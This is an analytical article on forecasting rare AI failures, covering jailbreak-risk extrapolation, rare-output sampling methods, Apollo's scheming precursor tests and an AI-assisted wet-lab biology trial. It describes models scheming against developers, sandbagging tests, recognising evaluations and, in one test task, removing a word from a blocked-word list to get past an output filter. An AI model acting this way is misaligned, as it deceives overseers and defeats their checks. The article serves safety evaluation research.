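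The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is surprisingly large, given that 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses probably made little practical difference, since forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average. A developer with 90,000 queries can ignore the difference between one in a trillion and one in a billion, but it matters over billions of queries.

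Most of the experiments behind these figures also used a narrow definition of harm, looking for one fixed sentence or keyword per topic. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted any answer that contained the keyword. The average error was only 0.17, but the smallest nonzero probability that 100 answers can show is 1%, which leaves much less room for large errors. The forecasts of whether any query would exceed a 50% elicitation probability were right 75% of the time.

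The method also worked fairly well without hostile users. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions, such as acting as a health assistant, and forecast how often it would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. The average error for behaviour frequency was 1.05, compared with 4.10 for the baseline. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's choice between two written options may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

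No deployment was more than about 1,000 times larger than its test set. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million. On the logarithmic scale of the fitted line, that is about twice as far as their longest forecast.

### Finding rare outputs with fewer samples

The tail method is only as accurate as the probabilities it uses, and measuring a small probability by plain sampling takes many model runs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods that need fewer runs to estimate how often random input would make a small transformer choose one particular next token. The true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and establishing them took about 4.3 billion samples for each combination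 of model and input type. Each method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for plain sampling to be of much use.

One approach was importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a triggering input occurs once in a million draws, and the evaluator changes how inputs are drawn so that it occurs once in 100. In 10,000 draws, about 100 will trigger the output. The change made each of these hits 10,000 times more likely, so each counts as 1/10,000 of a hit. The weighted total is about 0.01 hits in 10,000 draws, which gives an estimate of one in a million.

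The other approach fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates, so it doesn't need to find a triggering input. Both approaches outperformed plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two. But it can return zero if its search finds no trigger, which is a serious weakness when the goal is to find failures that nobody can produce on demand.

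In a follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), Parulekar and Liu point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted their estimates using the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have. Parulekar and Liu score unadjusted estimates and let the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Their estimator splits a rare event into stages, much as six successive one-in-ten chances make one in a million. It often did best when both kinds of error were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's activation method could do better because it tends to overestimate. All these results come from transformers with one, two or four layers.

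Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) extended importance sampling to larger models and whole answers in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They shifted a model's internal activations to create a less safe version, sampled harmful answers from that version, and corrected for the change. This method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so most outside evaluators couldn't use it on a commercial model.

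Their plain sampling results also show how much harmful behavior a test can miss by trying each question only once. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it gave its most likely answer to each. With 10,000 random samples per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

The newest method, which Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) present in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, samples only the original model. It periodically shifts the sampling budget towards partly written answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. More such methods are appearing, but Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, still describe the field as in its infancy.

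### Queries that the test set lacks

Even exact probabilities give a poor forecast if the test queries are unlike the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing both sets of queries from the same pool. Within each topic, those queries came from a single set of writing instructions, so they varied much less than real users' queries do.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public dataset. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast that extrapolated less than tenfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050 others from the same source, was 1.8 orders of magnitude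 too low.

Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into parts. One is random noise in the highest test scores. Another comes from a tail that bends instead of following a straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. A third arises when the test set contains no examples of a rare and especially risky kind of query, which makes the forecast too low.

Suppose that one query in 20,000 uses a trick that reliably defeats a model's safeguards. A test of 1,000 queries has about a 5% chance of including it, while a deployment of 100,000 will include it about five times. The scores on the other test queries may lie on a perfect line and still contain no information about the trick, so fitting a better curve to them would not help.

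Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They warn that training a model to lower a risk score can make the score a worse measure of safety, because the model may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't capture.

Slight changes in wording can matter as much as new tricks for defeating safeguards. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ordinary ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. Rewording one question raised the chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A test set with only the original wording would not have revealed this.

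Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to accurately forecast the risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every question must have had rewordings in both groups. This is much easier than forecasting the risk from new questions.

Testing whether the tail has the right shape is difficult too. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) warns that such estimates can give false positives. It proposes checks, fixed in advance, on how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes with the cut-off chosen for the tail.

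OpenAI has tried to solve the distribution problem by testing new models on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the new replies fell into each of 20 categories of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with the rates after release.

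Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behaviour OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as in how replies were sampled or how tools behaved. With a perfect simulation, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the change in users' queries between the two models mattered relatively little.

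Across all 20 categories, though, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It was more useful in the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in eight of them.

### Behaviours that nobody defined in advance

An evaluator must decide what outcome to look for before measuring its elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues define the outcome narrowly, as fixed sentences, so their forecast doesn't account for a model giving the same information in different words. Angell and colleagues criticise the method for this.

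A broad definition of failure requires a judge, usually another language model, which can wrongly flag harmless answers. If one answer in 100,000 is harmful and the judge flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the estimated failure rate will be about 100 times too high unless people review the flagged answers.

Williams and colleagues also ran an automated audit of the simulated conversations to look for misbehaviour they had not defined. They report that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This is a backtest, since they already knew about the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they set their detection threshold for new misbehaviour at about 0.003%, which matches the 3/*n* bound for 100,000 clean conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain 30,000 cases.

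### Rare outputs today and capabilities tomorrow

Each of these forecasts extends a trend to a larger number of queries, for one model in one set-up. A new model has a different trend, and a new tool or system prompt may also change it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this.

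The harmful outputs that Jones and colleagues studied also depended mostly on the models' propensity to produce them. Developers had trained the assistant models to refuse, and the question was how often they would fail to refuse. A late-emerging capability is different because a weak model may be unable to do the task however users phrase the request.

A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, but some of those probabilities are too small to matter in practice. If a working program has 1,000 tokens and a model gives each of them a probability of 50%, the chance of writing that program is about 1 in 10^301, and no realistic amount of use would produce it. By contrast, if a model succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts, someone who makes 300,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

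If that person can also check the answers automatically, the model already has the capability in practice. Directly measuring the chance of at least one success in many attempts takes a lot of sampling. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, estimate it from fewer samples by modelling how success rates vary between problems and sampling the hardest problems more. They assume that attempts are independent, so the forecasts don't cover users or agents who learn from failed attempts.

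Repeated sampling can also connect rare outputs to later models' capabilities. Hu, Liu and colleagues showed this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method called PassUntil. The evaluator samples answers to a question until one or two pass, up to a limit of about 100,000, then divides passes by attempts to get a success rate. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates around one in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with model size.

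The estimate for any one question is rough. If a model first passes on attempt 10,000, the 95% confidence interval for its pass rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 2,700. Averaging over many questions makes the trend clearer.

Hu and colleagues found that on several tasks, log(−log(success rate)) follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Jones and colleagues use the same double logarithm, but they extrapolate to more queries rather than to larger models. Hu and colleagues used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a 2.4-billion-parameter model would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems, and it solved 5.990%.

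That was the best of four such forecasts. The worst was for guessing films from emoji, a standard example of an emergent ability. It predicted 0.31%, which was about 19% too high. The forecasts also didn't reach far ahead, since the largest model used only roughly 2.6 times the training computation of the next largest. Snell and colleagues achieved a fourfold lead with fine-tuning.

PassUntil requires an automatic check of every answer, and it doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements. Some capabilities also improve faster than the straight line predicts. Hu and colleagues saw this "accelerated emergence" on five of eight tasks that required models to pick up unusual patterns from examples, so a line fitted to the weaker models would have underestimated the stronger ones. On the other three tasks, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000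 attempts, so a forecaster could conclude only that those models' success rates were probably below 3 in 100,000.

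## Apollo's precursor tests for scheming

Sampling more answers doesn't help when a model never succeeds, so evaluators sometimes test a component skill instead. If a dangerous capability requires that skill, a model without the skill can't have the capability, so a developer can rule it out even if no model has ever shown it. This reasoning fails if the capability doesn't require the skill, or if the model has the skill but the test doesn't bring it out.

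Apollo Research's July 2025 research note, *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*, compares Apollo's early precursor tests with its later tests for scheming itself. Meinke's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* describes scheming as an AI system covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while hiding its true capabilities and objectives.

### How a low score clears a model

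Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), decisions about developing and deploying a model can depend on such tests. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm, and lower "tracked" levels for significant harm. The company uses early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to each level. Critical levels also have alert thresholds, which a model should trigger if it might reach the level before the next full assessment. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development and deployment.

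One of the tracked levels concerns stealth (getting around basic oversight) and situational awareness (discovering and using facts about one's own deployment). In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a model would need both abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. They wrote eleven tests of situational awareness and five of stealth. A model and its immediate successors count as incapable of such harm if the model passes fewer than nine of the situational awareness tests or fewer than four of the stealth tests. None of the seven models they tested passed more than three situational awareness tests or two stealth tests.

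Google DeepMind used this reasoning in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). It reported that outside testers had found the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company's experts still thought severe harm very unlikely, because the model lacked the necessary stealth and situational awareness. It had solved three of the eleven situational awareness tests and one of the four stealth tests. At the time, the company called this approach exploratory and attached no formal rule for accepting risk to it. Its 2026 framework includes stealth and situational awareness in its rules for accepting risk.

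Because severe harm supposedly requires both abilities, a low score on either is enough to clear a model. A flaw in either set of tests can therefore clear a model that has both. Suppose each set misses 10% of the models that have the ability it tests for, and these misses are independent. The rule would then clear 19% of the models that have both abilities (1 − 0.9²).

Other developers make similar arguments. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) claims that the company's models were weak at deception on complex tasks, but adds that the company lacked high confidence in its elicitation.

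Regulators increasingly rely on the documents that contain these rules. As *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains, a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified risk management criteria. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own rules.

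### Two sets of tests, seven months apart

Apollo designed its precursor tests in May 2024 and used them to assess OpenAI's GPT-4o for the model's system card (its safety documentation). The tests covered two skills that Apollo considered important components of scheming: reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know.

In one self-reasoning task, the model must write an email containing a mild swearword, but a filter scrambles the word each time. To succeed, the model has to notice the scrambling, find the list of blocked words and remove the word from it. The easy version describes the filter and gives the list's location. The medium version suggests trying the word and looking for clues, and the hard version gives no hint. In a task about other people's knowledge, the model orders supplies for a party where the user will learn their baby's sex. It must use a doctor's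 email to choose the supplies without letting the user find out early.

The scheming tests followed in December 2024. Each gives the model a goal and puts it in a simulated workplace, where it discovers that its developers or users want something incompatible with that goal. Apollo then records whether the model deceives or undermines them to pursue its goal. The example Apollo gives has three versions, all of which tell the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The medium version also prompts the model to consider whether its developers share the goal. The easy version does the same and suggests ways to act on any conflict.

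For the backtest, Apollo tested 22 models on both sets of evaluations, running each one 100 times. A success rate of 10% measured over 100 runs has a standard error of three percentage points, so chance variation between runs probably explains little of a poor match between the two sets of results.

Apollo first checked that its easier versions were in fact easier. On the precursors, the easy version had a higher success rate than the medium one in 75.9% of comparisons and a lower rate in 8.3%. For scheming, the figures were 55.3% and 7.9%. The medium and hard versions tied much more often, because many models scored zero on both. Those zeros were an early sign that the hard precursor tasks were too hard to give a useful warning.

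### How well the precursors predicted scheming

Precursor scores correlated at 0.816 with a general capability score from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Scheming scores correlated with it at 0.412, which was not statistically significant. If all 22 models had a general score, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.60 to 0.92 for the precursors and about −0.01 to 0.71 for scheming. The scheming interval includes both no relationship and a strong one.

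Apollo also looked for rules of the kind a safety framework needs, such as "no model below 0.3 on the precursors exceeds 0.1 on scheming". Such a rule can turn out in four ways:

| | Scheming score of 0.1 or less | Scheming score above 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Precursor score below 0.3** | Correct all-clear | Miss |
| **Precursor score of 0.3 or more** | False alarm | Correct alarm |

A miss is the more serious error, because the developer releases or continues training a model that it wrongly believes can't scheme. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 12 of the 22 models score below 0.3 on the precursors, and three of those 12 score above 0.1 on scheming. Of the other ten, six score above 0.1 and four don't. The rule then misses three of the nine models it should have caught, so a quarter of its all-clears are wrong, and it raises four false alarms.

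Apollo tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each difficulty level. Some pairs produced few misses, but often for a trivial reason. For example, one pair set the scheming threshold at 0.85, and so few models are likely to exceed it that there would be few cases to miss. Many of the more useful pairs produced misses, and Apollo judged the error rates unacceptable for high-risk decisions.

Trying 100 pairs also makes it easier to find a good one by luck. A developer in May 2024 would have had to choose the thresholds before the scheming tests existed, so the best pair's backtest result probably overstates how well a real warning rule would have worked.

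If every model scored at least as high on the precursors as on the scheming tests, a rule with the same threshold for both would never miss, because any model above 0.2 on scheming would also be above 0.2 on the precursors. Apollo checked this condition, but its account is inconsistent about which score it expected to be higher. Its explanation makes sense only if the precursor scores were mostly higher on the easy and medium versions but not on the hard ones. The comparison also depends on how many hints the evaluators gave, because a hint raises a score without changing the model.

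Finally, Apollo fitted a straight line to predict scheming scores from precursor scores. The fit was poor overall. When precursor and scheming tests were matched by difficulty, the easy precursors predicted best, and Apollo describes the hard ones as neutral or actively misleading.

Apollo does not report whether the precursors predicted scheming better than the general capability score did, but the two correlations it gives provide a baseline for that comparison. General capability correlates at 0.816 with the precursor scores and at 0.412 with the scheming scores, so it alone explains 17% of the variance in scheming (0.412²). If general capability were the only link between the precursors and scheming, their expected correlation would be about 0.34 (0.816 × 0.412), and the precursors would explain only 11%. In that case the precursor tests would add nothing to the general score, and a public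 leaderboard would have given a slightly better prediction.

The backtest also doesn't test forecasting. Apollo gave both sets of tests to the same models, so the results can show whether the scores agree for a given model, but not whether precursor scores for one generation predict scheming in the next, which is a harder task.

### Why the precursors missed

According to Apollo, the hard tasks are difficult partly because they depend on a single unexpected insight. In the filter task, the model has to realise that something is altering its output, and such altering almost never happens in ordinary use. Very capable models often don't check for it and score zero. A score of zero therefore shows that the model missed this one fact, but gives little evidence of how well it could reason once it knew.

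Phuong and colleagues saw similar results but interpreted them differently. On four of their eleven awareness tests, no model succeeded even once in 50 attempts. When the researchers told the models about the relevant settings, success rates rose sharply. They took this to confirm that the models could act on the information but lacked the situational awareness to find it.

Both interpretations may be right, since failing to investigate is a real weakness. But a safety rule should clear a model for failing this task only if scheming requires the model to notice a filter on its own output. It may not, because a model could miss the filter and still understand a memo announcing that its developers plan to replace it.

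Every model failed the same four of the eleven tests, so a future model would have to pass at least two of those four to reach the threshold of nine. If those four resemble Apollo's hard tasks, a model could have the basic awareness that scheming requires and still stay below the threshold. Three of the eleven tests are revisions of tasks from the same 2024 paper as the filter task.

Another explanation is that the scheming tests measure a mix of capability and propensity. Apollo Research had hoped that strong instructions to pursue a goal would override a model's own inclinations and so isolate its capability, but it no longer believes this works reliably (*More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming*, 2025). A model that schemes in 70% of runs need not be more capable than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may only be less inclined to scheme.

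In Apollo's tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, the released version schemed about half as often as an early version when the prompt gave the model no goal, or a goal but no urging to pursue it. The difference was not significant when the prompt strongly urged the model to pursue a goal, and those prompts are closer to the ones in the backtest. Propensity to scheme may therefore have distorted the backtest less than the results without strong urging suggest.

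Propensity also explains only some of the errors. A capable model that declines to scheme gets a high precursor score and a low scheming score, which counts as a false alarm and weakens the correlation. Propensity can't explain a miss, where a model scores low on the precursors but is recorded as scheming. As Apollo points out, a model that schemes at all must be capable of basic scheming reasoning. A miss therefore means that the precursor tests measured an unnecessary skill, that they failed to detect a necessary one, or that Apollo wrongly counted harmless behaviour as scheming.

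The study is also small and informal. Apollo says it is less rigorous than a published paper and warns against drawing broad conclusions, and some of the 22 models are probably closely related. The results still count against relying on these particular precursors, because a developer who wants to use a test to clear a model needs positive evidence that the test works.

### Testing for scheming directly

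Apollo advises measuring the capability of interest directly whenever possible, and attempting a direct test before building a precursor test. A direct test avoids the doubtful assumption that the target capability requires the component that the precursor measures. Seven months after designing its precursor tests, Apollo had tests in which some models already schemed, so a direct test might have been possible earlier.

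Direct tests have their own weaknesses. Apollo found that newer models often check file sizes and dates in its simulated workplaces and notice when these are implausible, so it began generating believable dates for each scenario. Models said they were in a test and acted on that belief in fewer than 1% of cases, but Apollo could not read the reasoning of OpenAI's o-series models, and it expects awareness to grow. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports misbehaviour in around 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was set up for red-teaming. Models that recognised a test usually behaved more safely. Scoring can also be wrong. In the project behind *Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, one detector showed a dramatic effect that didn't exist and another missed a real response. The researchers discovered both errors only by reading transcripts.

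Precursor tests are most useful when a model would fail every direct test. If a model fails to sabotage a research programme, a developer can't tell from that failure how close it is to succeeding, but can learn something by testing whether the model recognises that it is being monitored. Precursor tests can also be safer, because the model doesn't have to carry out the dangerous act.

If evaluators use precursors, Apollo's results are a reason to choose easy ones. Phuong and colleagues say they aimed their tests at a relatively low capability level so that failure would be informative. A model that can't covertly add a number to an email is unlikely to outwit a security team. A model that can may still be harmless, so easy tests raise more false alarms, but they miss fewer dangerous models. However, the four unsolved awareness tests suggest that evaluators can struggle to predict which tasks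 will be easy for a model.

### What a failed test can establish

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which focuses on the dangers of advanced AI, doubt that better precursors would solve the problem. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, they argue that tests can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper one, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the model's abilities well enough.

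Their main example comes from a test of exploiting software flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially succeeded on only 5% of the tests for one type of flaw. When Google researchers gave the same model better tools and procedures, it succeeded on 71% with one attempt and 100% with several. A safety rule that cleared the model because of the 5% score would have depended on the quality of the first set-up.

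Forecasting a future model adds two assumptions: that measurable precursors exist, and that evaluators will detect them before the dangerous capability arrives. The second requires a large enough gap between the two. Suppose a developer runs its tests each time training computation grows by a factor *k*, and the dangerous capability appears when computation has grown by a factor *d* since the precursor appeared. If *d* is smaller than *k* and the timing of the tests is random on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test falls in the gap is

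log(d) / log(k)

If a dangerous capability appears at twice the scale of its precursor, testing at every fourfold increase in scale gives a 50% chance that a test falls between the two. Testing at every doubling would ensure that one does. But if a new training method or set of tools produces both together, testing more often before the change gives no warning.

Barnett and Thiergart think the problem is worst for misaligned systems. To guard against human misuse, evaluators only have to elicit a model's abilities better than attackers can, and they can test the finished model before release. A misaligned model might use abilities that no human managed to elicit, and could do harm during training or internal use. It would also have a reason to fail the precursor tests on purpose (sandbagging).

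The best defense of precursor tests is that a model's failure can make a dangerous capability unlikely enough to support a safety decision, even without a proven upper bound. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can scheme dangerously. If models with that ability pass the precursor test 90% of the time and other models pass it 20% of the time, a failure reduces the chance to about 1.4%. Easy tests and cautious thresholds can lower it further, and frequent testing makes a short gap between the precursor and scheming less dangerous. Google DeepMind says it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

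The reply depends on the 90% figure, which Apollo's results call into question. If capable models pass the precursor only half the time, the same failure lowers the chance only from 10% to 6.5%. Developers can estimate the pass rate by backtesting on models that already show a mild form of the target capability, as Apollo did, but they must then assume that the rate holds for more capable models that might be sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against sandbagging. Google DeepMind later checked Gemini 3 Pro's transcripts for it and found no examples, though some transcripts showed signs that the model was aware of being in an artificial environment. OpenAI added sandbagging to its Preparedness Framework as a research category in April 2025.

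Barnett and Thiergart would still use evaluations to trigger action. They propose that companies set conservative red lines and commit to halting development when a model crosses one, until they can make a more principled case that continuing is safe. They warn that companies will be under pressure to explain away alarms. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to respond to an alert by moving the threshold if it judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Moving the threshold may be reasonable after a false alarm, but outsiders would need to see the evidence for the new threshold to tell whether the company had corrected the rule or weakened it.

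## The virology test, the expert forecasts and the wet-lab trial

Apollo's hard precursor tests gave little information because so many models failed them. Models pass the virology test, but developers have to decide what a pass means. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. High scores on the Virology Capabilities Test influenced such decisions.

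Before a model with a good score on the virology test could contribute to an epidemic, someone would have to get useful answers from it, follow them successfully in a laboratory, and then cause harm with the result. Researchers have asked experts to forecast the whole sequence and have run a large trial of the laboratory step.

### A test of laboratory troubleshooting

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, developed the virology test to measure the practical knowledge that virologists use when an experiment goes wrong. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a new model's results on the test, virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting that have both legitimate and harmful uses, but leave out explicitly hazardous material.

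Hindustan Times reports that the virology test has 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 279, of which 172 require images. A score on only the 107 text questions in that version is not comparable with a score on the full test.

When SecureBio gave parts of the test to about three dozen leading experts, they averaged 22%. The latest models score 55% to 61% without human help, about as well as teams of top virologists. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties.

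Scoring better than experts on this test is less alarming than it sounds, because the expert average is low. A virologist who gets four out of five questions wrong may still run a productive laboratory, since real work allows time to consult a colleague or repeat an experiment. The test also measures only what a model knows. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of biology tasks for AI agents, points out that question-and-answer scores don't establish whether a model can use its knowledge to carry out multi-step research.

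### What experts thought a high score would mean

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Twenty-seven of the experts claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Everyone estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 scenarios about what AI models could do.

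*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey in which the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert did not expect models to do this until after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio to compare models with the teams, and found that o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025.

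The late date and the low baseline are connected. Let *q* be the chance that models reach the mark in time to affect the 2028 risk, and *r* the risk if they don't. For someone who holds both median estimates,

0.3% = q · 1.5% + (1 − q) · r

Since *r* can't be negative, *q* can't be more than 20%. The medians may come from different people, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the baseline was low partly because experts thought the benchmark result was unlikely to come soon.

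Another of the survey's results is a reason for caution about concluding that the risk is now 1.5%. The median expert put the risk slightly lower, at 1.25%, in a scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make living influenza virus. The difference may be noise, but this practical ability is much closer to an epidemic than a test score is, so it should have raised the estimate far more. Either the experts assumed that a model with a top score would also give people the practical ability, or their answers were too rough to separate the two scenarios.

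The estimate for the influenza scenario fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. So even if the experts were right about what models could do, the risk would depend on these safeguards as well as on how well models scored.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

The experts' estimates depended on the assumption that a model with expert knowledge could help a novice do the physical work. Nobody had tested this assumption on a large scale. Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, tested it in a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind.

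The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and 81% were undergraduates. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to a group with access to models and the internet, and 76 to a group with access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each group had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out what materials to use.

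The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The trial therefore examined whether models that scored well on the test could help people in practice.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers registered this outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

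| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Growing cells, participants who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The model group did slightly worse on the main outcome, but the difference was only one person, which is well within chance (P = 0.759). The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, which included basic pipetting and a final measurement. The difference in growing cells fell just short of significance among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (P = 0.025). This second comparison is less reliable because it excludes 25 people based on their attendance after random assignment, and because it is one of many the researchers made.

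There were other signs of modest help. The model group grew cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the model group completed the step. So the models seem to have helped people start tasks and get further, even when they didn't finish.

The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to the five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that access helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they registered in advance.

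### What the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Only 6.6% of the internet group finished, which made the trial much less sensitive. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had roughly a 36% chance of detecting the effect. It would have had a 73% chance if models had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%.

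Given the internet group's five successes, the model group would have needed at least 13 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under the trial's own test. That is a success rate of 17%, more than two and a half times the internet group's.

The trial can't show that the models gave no help, but it limits how much they could have given. For the main outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is very hard to reconcile with a fivefold improvement. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect."

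That conclusion applies to people like these participants, working under these conditions. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

### Forecasts that missed in opposite directions

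Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a second panel to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

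| Group | Internet alone | Models and internet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. The panel as a whole expected models to more than double the success rate, and even the superforecasters expected about three times as many successes in the model group as occurred.

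The trial was large enough to contradict these forecasts, though it may have been too small to detect modest help. If the true success rate in the model group had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the superforecasters' 16%, it would have been about 0.4%.

In the first survey, experts predicted that models would reach the benchmark result at least five years later than they did. In the second, forecasters overestimated the practical help from models that had already achieved that result. A forecaster who became more bullish about AI after the first mistake would have done worse on the second survey. The surveys had different panels, so they don't show that the same people made both errors. But together they suggest that knowledge scores can rise much faster than experts expect while practical benefits lag behind.

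Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is true of their forecasts of success rates. But the virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how well novices would do in both groups. The ratio of their two median forecasts is 1.33, compared with 2 for the superforecasters. The trial's pooled estimate for a typical task was 1.42, so the virologists may have had a better sense of how much models help than of how hard the work is for a beginner. This reading is tentative because a ratio of medians isn't the median of each person's ratio, and the pooled estimate is very uncertain.

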